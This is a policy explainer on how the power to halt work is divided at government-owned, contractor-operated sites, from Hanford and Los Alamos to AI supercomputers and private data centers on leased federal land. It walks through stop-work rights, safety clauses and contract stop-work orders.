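# Who can stop the work at government-owned, contractor-operated AI projects

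## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated facility?

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility is a site where the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a company, university or nonprofit employs the staff and runs the site under contract. The United States builds its nuclear weapons and does much of its largest-scale science at such sites. The Energy Department owns most of the best-known ones. The arrangement has recently become a template for large AI computing projects, in which the government might supply land, power or money and a company would supply the engineers.

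When the government owns a facility and a contractor operates it, the power to stop work is also divided. At a laboratory that handles plutonium, a technician who notices a torn glove on a sealed work cabinet can stop the job, and the laboratory director can close the building. A federal official in an office nearby can suspend the contract, and the Secretary of Energy can eventually hire a different contractor. Using one of these powers does not necessarily trigger the others. For example, a contractor can lose its contract while the plant keeps running under a successor. Who can stop the work therefore depends on which work is meant and how much of it.

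### Who owns the site and who runs it

Of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, 16 are GOCOs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the department manages directly, according to *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Headquarters can give orders to a government-run site through a single chain of command, but its orders to a GOCO must also go through a contract.

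A privately owned plant that sells to the government also differs from a GOCO. When a shipbuilder makes submarines in its own yard, the Navy can cancel an order or refuse delivery, but the company decides what else happens there. If the relationship breaks down, the company keeps the yard, whereas the government would keep a GOCO facility.

A GOCO is most easily confused with a private facility on government land, which may look like part of the federal site. A company leases a plot on a military base or laboratory reservation, puts up its own building and installs its own machines. The government is only the landlord, and unless it also buys the work done inside, its powers come from the lease and from general law. This distinction matters for AI data centers on federal land.

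Ownership can be unclear even at the weapons plants. The government is expanding its Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, through lease-to-own agreements that GAO values at $6.4 billion.

### The contract and the research center

Two official labels overlap with GOCO. The first is the management and operating contract, the Energy Department's long-term contract for running a whole laboratory or plant. *Subpart 17.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal purchasing rules, defines it as a contract to operate, maintain or support a research, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, which must "wholly or principally" serve one or more of the agency's major programs. Other agencies could use this form if they had the legal authority, but in practice only the Energy Department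 does.

The government repays the contractor's allowable costs and usually adds a small fee. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, the fee averages under 3.5% of annual operating costs across the department's research centers, and under 1% at the laboratories of its Office of Science. Taxpayers therefore normally pay most of the bill for idle staff and buildings when work stops.

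The purchasing rules also bar a contractor of this kind from supervising government personnel (except incidentally, in training them), using police or regulatory powers beyond guarding the plant, or settling basic government policy. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the work is so specialized that the government often has little ability to replace a contractor or to get others to compete. The regulation therefore requires contracting officers to secure "broad and continuing rights" for the government to step into technical and managerial decisions. These rights take the place of the threat to go elsewhere, which is a buyer's best leverage in an ordinary purchase but is weak here.

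The second label is the federally funded research and development center. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* describes this as an organization that meets a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor its usual contractors could meet as well. The center gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including sensitive or proprietary data. In return, it must act in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it, and stay free of conflicts of interest. The government also does not intend the center to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. This condition would be awkward for an AI company that sells its own models.

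The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes these centers as a special type of GOCO. That description fits Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, better than it fits the centers that the think tank RAND runs for the Pentagon from its own offices. Some GOCOs are not research centers. The Pantex plant in Texas, for example, is a factory that assembles and takes apart warheads under a management and operating contract.

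The Army's ammunition plants are the more traditional, military version of this arrangement. The Army owns Lake City in Missouri, which makes rifle and machine-gun cartridges, and Holston in Tennessee, which makes explosives, and contractors run both. Their defense contracts differ from those of the Energy Department's laboratories and leave more room for outside business. Lake City's operators have sold cartridges from the plant to civilian buyers, while an Energy Department laboratory takes outside work only as its contract allows.

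### From Hanford and Los Alamos to the Energy Department

The Energy Department's version goes back to the Manhattan Project, the Second World War program to build an atomic bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the project, but the government had neither the physics expertise nor the manufacturing skill it required, according to the Department of Energy's *Discussion of the Origin, Characteristics, and Significance* (2007). The Army acquired sites, paid for the plants and had others run them.

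For plutonium, the government chose Hanford, in Washington State, and asked the chemical company du Pont to build and operate the plant. Du Pont was reluctant. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a document between the company and the government, records that du Pont's people spent three days in November 1942 reviewing the research at the University of Chicago. They reported serious difficulties, though none that was clearly fatal. The company suggested comparing plutonium with the two rival routes to a bomb, and a committee of five, including three du Pont employees, spent six days doing so. The government then asked again. Du Pont objected that it was completely inexperienced, but the government insisted, and the company signed a letter contract on December 21.

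Du Pont had reason to hesitate. By September 1943 the world's supply of plutonium was about four millionths of a pound, and the plant was supposed to produce a pound a day. The memorandum also describes an early form of shared authority, in which du Pont recommended the equipment, the University of Chicago concurred and the government accepted.

Du Pont ran Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. The company was still sensitive about accusations of profiteering in the First World War, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program. It also offered the government all patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946, but du Pont later returned to the bomb business to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it would collect a second dollar for that work.

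*History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) recounts that the University of California took on Los Alamos in 1943 and that its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, meant the arrangement to end with the war. Instead, the university ran the laboratory for about sixty years without having to compete for the contract. It still has a share in running it. *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (Physics Today, 2018) reported that the contract went in 2018 to Triad National Security, a partnership of the university, Texas A&M and the nonprofit Battelle.

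In 1946 Congress made the wartime arrangement permanent by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, and allowing it to hire contractors for government-owned plants. The Senate committee behind the law wanted to reconcile a government monopoly on bomb material with a free-enterprise economy. By 1951 the Commission was comparing its contractors to the branch offices of an industrial company. Under principles it set that year, which the Department of Energy reprints, the Commission was legally responsible for the atomic program, so it needed full access to information about the contractor's performance and whatever control it found necessary. The contractor was to use its own initiative as far as the law allowed. Formally, the Commission had more power, since it decided how much control it needed. But a contractor that knows the work better than the agency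 does has plenty of room to act independently, and in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) the Supreme Court described these contractors as having "substantial autonomy" in their operations.

The government uses contractors partly because they can hire people it would struggle to recruit. W. Kenneth Davis, Deputy Secretary of Energy from 1981 to 1983, wrote in *GOCO History in DOE* that even in wartime, recruiting the right managers, scientists and engineers as government employees would probably have been nearly impossible, and slower too. One reason is that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The Department of Energy also likes being able to change the managing organization without breaking up the laboratory.

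These arguments are more about talent than control, and most come from people who ran the system. GAO has reported for more than 30 years that the department oversees these contractors inadequately.

### Who is who at a laboratory today

Federal employees are a small share of the workforce in this arrangement. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the separately organized agency within the Energy Department that is responsible for nuclear weapons, has eight GOCO sites. In fiscal year 2022, about 59,000 contractor employees worked at those sites, more than thirty for each of the roughly 1,800 federal employees in the whole agency, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025).

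In January 2026 the Energy Department had 80 construction and equipment projects costing more than $50 million each under way at its 16 contractor-operated laboratories and five other weapons plants and sites. GAO puts their total cost at up to $65.5 billion.

The main people and offices at a typical site are these.

| Role | Side | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Contractor | Carries out the task |
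| Laboratory director | Contractor | Runs the site from day to day |
| Parent company or university | Contractor | Stands behind the operating company |
| Field office | Government | Oversees the contract, safety and security on site |
| Contracting officer | Government | Can bind the government, and can change, suspend or end the contract |
| Headquarters program office | Government | Sets requirements and checks results |
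| Secretary of Energy | Government | Heads the department and authorizes the use of this form of contract |

Laboratory directors are contractor employees, though outsiders often take them for government officials. Some directors now make decisions that federal officials used to make. After a March 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Energy, the Office of Science let laboratory directors approve the main stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories. Office of Science officials expect the change to save time and money. GAO warned that it could weaken federal oversight but said it was too early to judge the results.

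The field office, which the Office of Science calls a "site office", is the government's permanent presence. At Ames National Laboratory in Iowa, for example, it sets expectations for the contractor, authorizes work and gives feedback, according to the Department of Energy's *Contract Management*. Its staff can know a lot about a laboratory, but they don't run it.

Government officials have limited authority over a contractor's employees, as a dispute at Los Alamos shows. After a spy scandal there in 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted a list of laboratory employees fired, but the director, John Browne, refused. Richardson then invited him to breakfast at a restaurant in Santa Fe, brought reporters and repeated the demand on camera. According to Pelfrey, Browne refused again. Richardson's department owned the laboratory, but the people on the list worked for the university that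 operated it. The department later proposed removing the university's responsibility for security at the weapons laboratories, but found no support in Congress. After further trouble over the laboratory's business practices, the government used a powerful but slow form of leverage by putting the contract out to competition when it expired in 2005.

### Four things that can stop

The smallest thing that can be stopped is a single task. For example, if a crew is replacing a pump and somebody smells smoke, the job stops while the rest of the plant keeps running. Stop-work authority is the power of a person on site to halt a dangerous activity immediately.

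Shutting down a facility does not always make it safe, and someone still has to look after it. Rods of boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons, could stop the chain reaction in Hanford's reactors. But the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* warned that a reactor, once run, would stay radioactive for months even with all its uranium removed, and that the uranium would keep giving off heat and need constant cooling for much of its time in storage.

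The government can also act through the contract, under clauses described later. The contracting officer can suspend work with a written stop-work order, or the government can end the contract. Ending the contract may not stop the activity, because another contractor can continue it. When du Pont left Hanford, General Electric went on making plutonium there.

The last case is a system already in use. Once a warhead has left the factory for a military base, nobody at the factory can switch it off or call it back by stopping work. The people who can are elsewhere and answer to a different department.

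The same division applies to AI. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A training run is the computation that produces such a model, and it lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. An engineer might cancel one experiment within a training run, the operator might shut the data center, and an agency might suspend the contract. But a model, unlike a warhead, can be in several places at once, and none of these actions stops copies already running on computers elsewhere.

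The worker who halts a job usually cannot decide alone to resume it. That decision belongs to a supervisor or the laboratory's management, and at some nuclear facilities to federal officials. Restart authority largely determines how much effect a stop has. If the manager who wanted the job finished can restart it ten minutes later, the worker has only delayed it briefly, while a shutdown that needs federal approval to lift can last for months. Officials who had no part in the original halt also gain some influence, because they can keep a site closed by declining to approve the restart.

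## Which AI projects does the government own, and which does it only host?

AI projects on federal land range from supercomputers the government owns to private data centers it only hosts. The table sorts current projects by who owns the land, the machines and the model weights, and by who operates them. The weights have their own column because a company's model can run on a government machine.

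| Project | Land | Machines | Weights | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory supercomputers (El Capitan, Venado) | Government | Government | Usually the company, for a company's model | Laboratory contractor |
| New Genesis Mission machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge | Government | Unclear | Varies by model | Laboratory contractor |
| Tools and computing credits from companies | Private | Company | Usually the company | Company |
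| Private data centers on leased federal land | Government, in places with private land alongside | Developer or its tenant | Tenant or its customers | Developer or its tenant |

Only the laboratory supercomputers are clearly GOCOs.

### Supercomputers at the weapons laboratories

The government owns the supercomputers El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Venado, at Los Alamos. Both laboratories are also government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The machines can simulate nuclear reactions, decaying materials and the effects of weapons, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

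On Venado, Los Alamos also runs OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Installing a company's model on a government computer does not normally make the government the model's owner. The laboratory's staff can shut down the computer or erase their copy, but OpenAI keeps its own copies and can continue selling the model to others. The agreement between the laboratory and OpenAI determines what each may forbid the other to do. The same problem arises with company models in military networks.

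The government normally has at least the right to use what it pays a laboratory to produce, including AI models the laboratory develops itself. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with its laboratories and industry.

Working with companies also makes the laboratory's boundaries less clear. CSIS points out that classified weapons systems stay on closed networks, while much of the data preparation and model training happens in less restricted places. An intruder looking for a company's trade secrets there might also find information related to nuclear weapons. The laboratory and the company therefore depend on each other's security, although neither runs the other's systems.

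### The Genesis Mission

*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission as a federal program, led by the Energy Department, that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The White House announced the program in November 2025. Its main infrastructure is a platform connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets.

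In an ordinary purchase, an agency says what it needs, companies bid, and the agency pays the winner. In much of the Genesis Mission, companies instead contribute computing power, software or staff time in the hope of earning revenue later. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, described this approach to Host (2026) and called it refreshing in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. His company sells to governments, so he is hardly neutral, but the published commitments fit his description.

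In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, which brings companies and public researchers together. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google also contributed. A compute credit lets a researcher use a company's machines up to a certain value, but the company keeps the machines. So the $2.4 billion probably adds little to what the government owns.

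The mission also distributes federal money. One funding opportunity was worth $293 million, and large teams had to include a private partner to apply. According to Wilkinson, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards.

The government has less leverage over a company that donates a service than over one that sells it. An agency has no payments to withhold from a donor, and the donor can threaten to end the service. The agency can still refuse the gift or tell its own researchers not to use it, and companies that hope for federal revenue later have a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

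Ownership is hardest to establish for the new machines that two laboratories are building with vendors. Argonne National Laboratory is working with Nvidia on Solstice and Equinox, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory is working with AMD on Lux and Discovery. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the platform but does not say who owns its hardware.

If a laboratory buys a machine and the government reimburses it, the machine normally becomes government property, and the arrangement is fully a GOCO. If the vendor keeps title and the laboratory supplies the building and electricity, the government is closer to a host. The difference might not matter much in an emergency, because laboratory staff could cut the power either way. It would matter more for everyday decisions, because a vendor that owns the machine could reserve part of its capacity for other customers or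 remove the machine when the agreement ends.

### Private data centers on leased land

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 federal sites that could hold AI data centers, and it later sought developers for four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The Army is running a similar program on its bases. The latest available accounts of the main projects' progress follow.

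| Site | Company | Planned size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 gigawatts | Groundbreaking in March 2026; leasing unfinished in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Developer selected by July 2026; leasing unfinished in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations from July 2026 |
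| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory (Energy) | None named | Not set | Call for applications, September 2025 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026 |

The terms are similar from site to site. For Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) asked applicants to build, operate and eventually decommission the data center entirely at their own expense. At Idaho National Laboratory, the department expected projects to be viable without direct government funding, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025), by McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues at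 the law firm Holland & Knight.

When the department sought proposals for Oak Ridge, one of the original Manhattan Project sites, Joel Bradburne, then the acting head of its cleanup office, nevertheless said it would play a role in "Manhattan Project 2.0". In the 1940s, though, the government owned both the land and the plants at Oak Ridge.

A Department of Energy spokesman told Pounds in August 2026 that the department was turning down the Oak Ridge proposals for now and concentrating on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

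The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant. In a March 2026 fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) said it was leasing federal land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a company in the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The first phase covers 189 acres of the federal site, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). A November term sheet from Pike County (2026), the local government, describes a full campus of several thousand acres at and around the site, with up to 17 data center buildings. Salley reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (2026) that officials finalized the nonbinding term sheet at 1:30 a.m. and county commissioners approved it that day.

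SB Energy will build and own the Ohio data center, and OpenAI will rent it. Nvidia will supply all the chips and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments under certain conditions. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported that the campus will stand partly on private land, where the Energy Department is not the landlord. OpenAI expects the first capacity in 2028.

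At Paducah, another former enrichment plant, the investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate the data center, and the power company NextEra is to build and own the power plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) reports that the private investment is more than $100 billion and that construction is expected to finish in 2031. The department's cleanup of the old plant will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

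Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium for weapons, is at an earlier stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. NNSA (2026) said the choice was not a final award and that any agreement would still need permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

The Army's first deals are also not final. It conditionally chose Carlyle, an investment firm, and CyrusOne, a data center company, to finance, build, operate, maintain and decommission data centers at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). At the time, it expected the Fort Bliss center to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway center in fiscal year 2029.

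In late November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. The leases would last 25 years and could be extended. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reported that the Army prefers a power plant and a data center together, and would consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone. Companies have until January 18, 2027 to respond.

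### What can a landlord stop?

The government has the most power over these projects before it signs a lease. It can turn developers away, as the Energy Department did at Oak Ridge. Before leasing land, the department has to consider its own need for the site, the environmental effects and the interests of local communities and tribes, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* by Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Perkins Coie.

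Once it signs a lease, the government has fewer options, and Army leases of this kind can last up to 50 years. The agency can inspect the site and require the developer to follow the law and restore the land at the end. Doran and colleagues note that private landlords usually ask for less. But the right to inspect the site does not let the agency order a pause in a training run there.

The government might be able to end the lease. Section 2667 of Title 10, the law behind the Army leases, requires each lease to let the Army revoke it at any time, unless the Army finds that omitting this power would promote national defense or the public interest. A developer borrowing billions of dollars has good reason to ask for that exception. Whether the Army can revoke the Fort Bliss and Dugway leases at any time will depend on the negotiations. At Energy Department sites, the government's power to end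 a lease will also depend on its terms.

Even if the government can revoke a tenant's right to use the site, eviction would be a clumsy response to one dangerous training run. It would probably start a legal fight over the buildings, and the tenant could continue elsewhere with a copy of the weights. A stop-work order under an operating contract is more precise because it can halt just part of the work.

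At Portsmouth, an official who wanted to stop a training run would have to go through two companies. The Energy Department leases space to an affiliate of SB Energy, and SB Energy leases space to OpenAI. The department's lease does not make OpenAI a department contractor, so an order to OpenAI would need some other legal basis. To stop a run on a government-owned machine at Los Alamos, the official could go straight to the contracting officer.

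The government might not control the electricity either. SB Energy, NextEra and Amentum plan to build power generation for their projects. At Paducah, the Kentucky Public Service Commission, a state regulator, must approve the power agreement.

The government could gain more control by becoming a customer. Applicants at Idaho could offer the government computing capacity, and the Army expects its projects to improve the computing available to soldiers. An agency that buys computing from a data center on its land needs a separate contract, typically with audit rights, security requirements and a duty to report incidents. The agency could then stop the work it was paying for, but the company could keep serving other customers in the same building.

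### Who enforces worker safety on leased land?

The Energy Department itself regulates the safety of contractor employees at its GOCO sites. Safety at most other private employers is regulated by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, or by a state agency with an OSHA-approved program. When the Energy Department leases land to an independent business, it can give up its role as safety regulator there.

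An April 2026 Federal Register notice transferred responsibility for worker safety on parcels at four sites. According to OSHA's *Addendum to the Memorandum of Understanding with the Department of Energy* (2026), OSHA took over the Idaho parcels, and state agencies took over those at Hanford, the Nevada National Security Site and Savannah River. The parcels are for private energy projects, whose owners and operators have no contract with the Energy Department. The notice does not cover data centers.

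But the reasoning could apply to data centers too. Under a 2000 agreement, the two departments can make such a transfer if the private business does not work for the Energy Department and its employees are unlikely to receive 25 millirems or more of radiation a year from the department's sources. Twenty-five millirems is less than a tenth of what the average American receives from natural sources. A data center serving only private customers could meet both conditions, but one that also did computing for the department might not meet the first.

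There is already a precedent at Oak Ridge's East Tennessee Technology Park, which contained one of the two places that the department offered to data center developers. An earlier OSHA notice, which took effect in December 2025, moved safety oversight of about 711 acres of the park to the state's safety agency, according to PRIA's *OSHA Takes More Safety Control at Oak Ridge Energy Properties*, a summary by a policy-tracking service.

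The transfer removes one of the Energy Department's reasons to be on the site. OSHA inspectors can cite an employer for exposed wiring or unsafe scaffolding, and if danger is imminent, OSHA can ask a federal court to halt the work. But OSHA's job is to protect the people in the building, and it does not judge whether the model they are training is dangerous to anyone else.

### How much of the new capacity is GOCO?

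Most of the new "federal" AI capacity may not be GOCO. The data centers planned for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River total 12.8 gigawatts, and all of them would be private. El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, uses about 0.03 gigawatts. The Genesis machines would not close this gap even if the government owned all of them. Solstice, for example, was announced with 100,000 Nvidia chips and would need about 0.2 gigawatts, assuming roughly two kilowatts for each chip and its cooling.

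This comparison is between plans and a machine that already works. Some of the plans may fail, as the one at Oak Ridge has for now. Part of the Portsmouth campus will also be on private land, so calling all of it federal is an overstatement. But the government-owned machines would make up the larger share only if developers abandoned nearly all of the planned capacity. None of the projects is the single, central AI effort that some people have proposed, in which the government might own the computers and the models as well as the land.

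## Who can order work to stop under a laboratory contract?

The rules for stopping work at an Energy Department laboratory depend on the reason for stopping and the time available. A coolant leak, for example, begins as an emergency and can end as a contract dispute.

Suppose a contractor runs a large computer in a government-owned machine room. Pipes carry water past the chips to cool them, and copper bars above the racks carry electricity. A technician changing a filter sees water dripping toward the bars. The water could electrocute someone or start a fire.

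Several people could use the following powers, listed roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who can restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | Contractor's worker | Imminent risk of death or serious injury, with no time for normal reporting | No fixed limit | Laboratory management |
| Stopping dangerous work | Contractor's worker | Imminent danger or another serious hazard to employees | No fixed limit | Laboratory management |
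| Closing a room or building | Laboratory director | Any reason | No fixed limit | Laboratory director |
| Federal safety order | Contracting officer, and at some laboratories any Energy Department employee | Substantial harm, imminent danger or, for the contracting officer, an unresolved safety violation | No fixed limit | Contracting officer |
| Compliance order | Secretary of Energy | Actual or possible breach of the worker safety rule | No fixed limit | Secretary of Energy |
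| Stop-work order | Contracting officer, with a superior's approval | Any reason, usually a pending decision | 90 days, unless both sides extend it | Contracting officer, with the same approval; if the order expires, the contractor must resume work |
| Withholding money | Energy Department or Congress | Lack of funds or a change of priorities | Until money arrives | Whoever supplies the money |
| Termination | Contracting officer | The government's interest, or the contractor's default | Permanent | Nobody, without a new agreement |

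### The first minute

The technician can act first. Part 851 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the worker safety rule for Department of Energy contractors, gives workers the right to decline a task and the right to stop work, according to the text in FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*.

Workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring them, and that they have no time to report the hazard in the normal way. If a supervisor tells the technician to finish changing the filter under the drip, the technician can refuse.

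Workers can also stop other people's work when they find employees facing imminent danger or another serious hazard, so the technician could halt the electricians in the next row. But workers must act in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in the site's safety program. The laboratory writes those procedures, which determine whether the technician may hit the emergency power switch or has to call a control room instead.

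The head of the field office reviews the contractor's safety and health program. Under the federal regulation *Worker Safety and Health Program* (eCFR, 2006), the program takes effect if the department neither approves nor rejects it within 90 days. A contractor without an approved program may not do any work.

The Department of Energy (2015) has told contractors that they must set up procedures for both rights and tell workers about them. The department's workplace poster, *Job safety and health* (2024), lists a right to "stop work in imminently dangerous conditions". It omits the rule's "other serious hazards", so a worker who knows only the poster might think the right is narrower than it is.

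Part 851 also covers subcontractors at any level who do the department's work on its sites, so a repair technician from the computer's manufacturer would normally have the same rights as the laboratory's own staff. The rule does not apply where OSHA regulates safety, as it does on some of the leased land described earlier. A later section covers proposed exemptions.

Refusing dangerous work can still be risky for the worker. The department has a separate complaint procedure for contractor employees who suffer retaliation. Under the version of its rules that CustomsMobile republishes, employees who refused a dangerous activity can use it only if they first asked the employer to remove the danger and the employer would not. They must also have reported the danger no later than 30 days after refusing. A technician who jumps back from dripping water has no time to ask first, but if the technician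 is ordered back in, it would be prudent to ask the supervisor to cut the power before refusing.

A federal employee on site may also be able to stop work. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the contract lets "any DOE employee", not only safety inspectors, use the government's safety stop when the contractor's acts or failures cause substantial harm or imminent danger. Only the contracting officer may stop work or shut down facilities for any other reason, according to the laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority*.

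The Brookhaven clause interprets a standard contract term about government orders to a contractor, so it probably decides only which federal official can give such an order. Read literally, it would also prevent the laboratory's own director from closing a building for a reason unrelated to safety. The clause is probably a common department form rather than one written for Brookhaven, because the contract of Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, has a clause with the same title and number.

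### The first hour

Within an hour, the laboratory's management learns of the problem. The director can close the machine room, the building or the whole site without relying on a special clause, because the contractor employs the staff and operates the equipment. The director does not have to show that anyone is in danger, and could shut the computer down because of a security breach or a badly designed experiment.

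The contractor may have a duty, as well as the power, to stop work for safety reasons. Part 851 requires it to provide a workplace free from recognized hazards that could cause death or serious physical harm. Clause 970.5223-1 of the purchasing rules, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), is the department's standard safety clause for these contracts. It makes managers and supervisors responsible for protecting employees, the public and the environment.

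The contractor can also stop its subcontractors' work. The department requires a similar safety clause in subcontracts for complex or hazardous work on its sites, so a firm repairing the cooling pipes should have one in its subcontract. The contractor can then halt the repairs without asking the contracting officer. The contractor is still responsible to the department for safety, whoever does the work.

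If only the technician and the director have stopped the work, the laboratory decides when to restart it, and would normally want the leak repaired, the bars dry and an electrician's inspection complete first. But under the safety clause, the department and the contractor agree in advance on the conditions for starting and running an operation, and those conditions become binding terms of the contract. If one of them is a working leak detector, the director cannot waive it, even if scientists are waiting for the machine.

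A long shutdown can cost the contractor some of its fee, although the government normally reimburses the laboratory's running costs. Jefferson Lab's operator could earn a performance fee of up to about $3.2 million in fiscal year 2019. It received 84% of that, down from 94% the year before, a drop of about $334,000. The contract also offered extra years for good performance, which were probably worth more than a small change in the fee. A director therefore has a financial reason to restart quickly, but also a reason to avoid an accident that could lose the company the contract.

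### The first day

If the laboratory mops the floor, tapes the leaking joint and plans to turn the computer back on that evening, the contracting officer can then use the safety clause to order all or part of the work to stop.

The clause allows the contracting officer to order work to stop if the contractor fails to resolve a breach of safety requirements, or if its acts or failure to act cause substantial harm or imminent danger to the environment, employees or the public. The taped joint could meet either condition. But if a hose simply failed and the laboratory responded well, the contracting officer would have little basis for an order, because both conditions depend on what the contractor did or failed to do.

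Under the clause, the contracting officer can order work to stop without a superior's approval. The order has no expiration date, so work stays stopped until the contracting officer authorizes a restart, which is entirely at the officer's discretion. The contractor cannot claim extra time, extra fee or damages for the stoppage.

The clause does not specifically deal with ordinary costs, such as the wages of idle technicians. The government would probably keep reimbursing these costs unless it found that the contractor had incurred them improperly.

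The same rule about restarting should apply if a federal inspector stops the job at Brookhaven. The inspector acts under the safety clause, which leaves the decision to resume with the contracting officer and doesn't let the inspector authorize a restart. This prevents an inspector from lifting the order under pressure, but a mistaken order could keep a room closed until the contracting officer deals with it.

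Several people may have stopped the same work, and satisfying one of them does not satisfy the others. If the contracting officer has closed the room, the director cannot reopen it just because the pipe is fixed. If the director has also closed it, the contracting officer can withdraw the federal order, but the safety clause does not let the officer make the director run equipment the director thinks is dangerous. The department could respond to a refusal by reducing the contractor's fee or, eventually, replacing the contractor.

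Only some federal contracts have this safety clause. The *Contract clauses* section of the Energy Department's purchasing rules calls for it where the department itself enforces worker safety. For the clause to be included, the contractor must also keep the department's work separate from its other work, and the operation must be large enough to support its own safety services, among other conditions. A private data center on leased land would not have the clause if it had no contract with the department.

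Under Part 851, the Secretary of Energy can also issue a compliance order, which can require a contractor to stop work over an actual or potential breach of the worker safety rule. The order takes effect immediately unless it sets another date. The contractor has 15 days to ask the Secretary to change or withdraw it, but has to obey in the meantime. A copy must be posted near where the problem occurred.

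The department can also reduce the fee of a contractor that continues to break the rule. If the government has agreed to cover the contractor's nuclear accident claims, the department can fine it up to $121,876 per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. The department cannot impose both penalties for the same violation.

### The first month

By the end of the month, the danger may be gone. The power is off, the room is dry and nobody is working near the copper bars. But the leak has shown that the cooling system may be badly designed, and the department wants time to decide whether to replace it or move the project to another laboratory.

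The contracting officer can issue a stop-work order under clause 52.242-15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The clause lets the officer stop all or part of the work "at any time", even if there is no danger, according to eCFR's *Stop-Work Order* (1989). The order must be in writing and labeled as a stop-work order. It lasts 90 days from delivery, unless the contract sets a shorter period, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

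The contractor must obey a stop-work order immediately and try to keep its costs down. For example, it might cancel deliveries of new computer racks but keep enough technicians to look after the installed ones.

The accompanying instructions for officials, in eCFR's *Stop-work orders*, are more restrictive than the clause. Someone above the contracting officer must approve the order. Officials should generally use one only when they need time to make a decision and negotiating a pause with the contractor is impractical. The instructions give technical advances, engineering breakthroughs and program changes as examples of reasons for an order, so other reasons may also qualify.

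The order should describe the work that must stop and explain what to do about subcontracts and further purchases. The contracting officer should then promptly discuss it with the contractor and change it if necessary. This procedure suits a project with a doubtful cooling system, but it would be much too slow if water were dripping onto live equipment.

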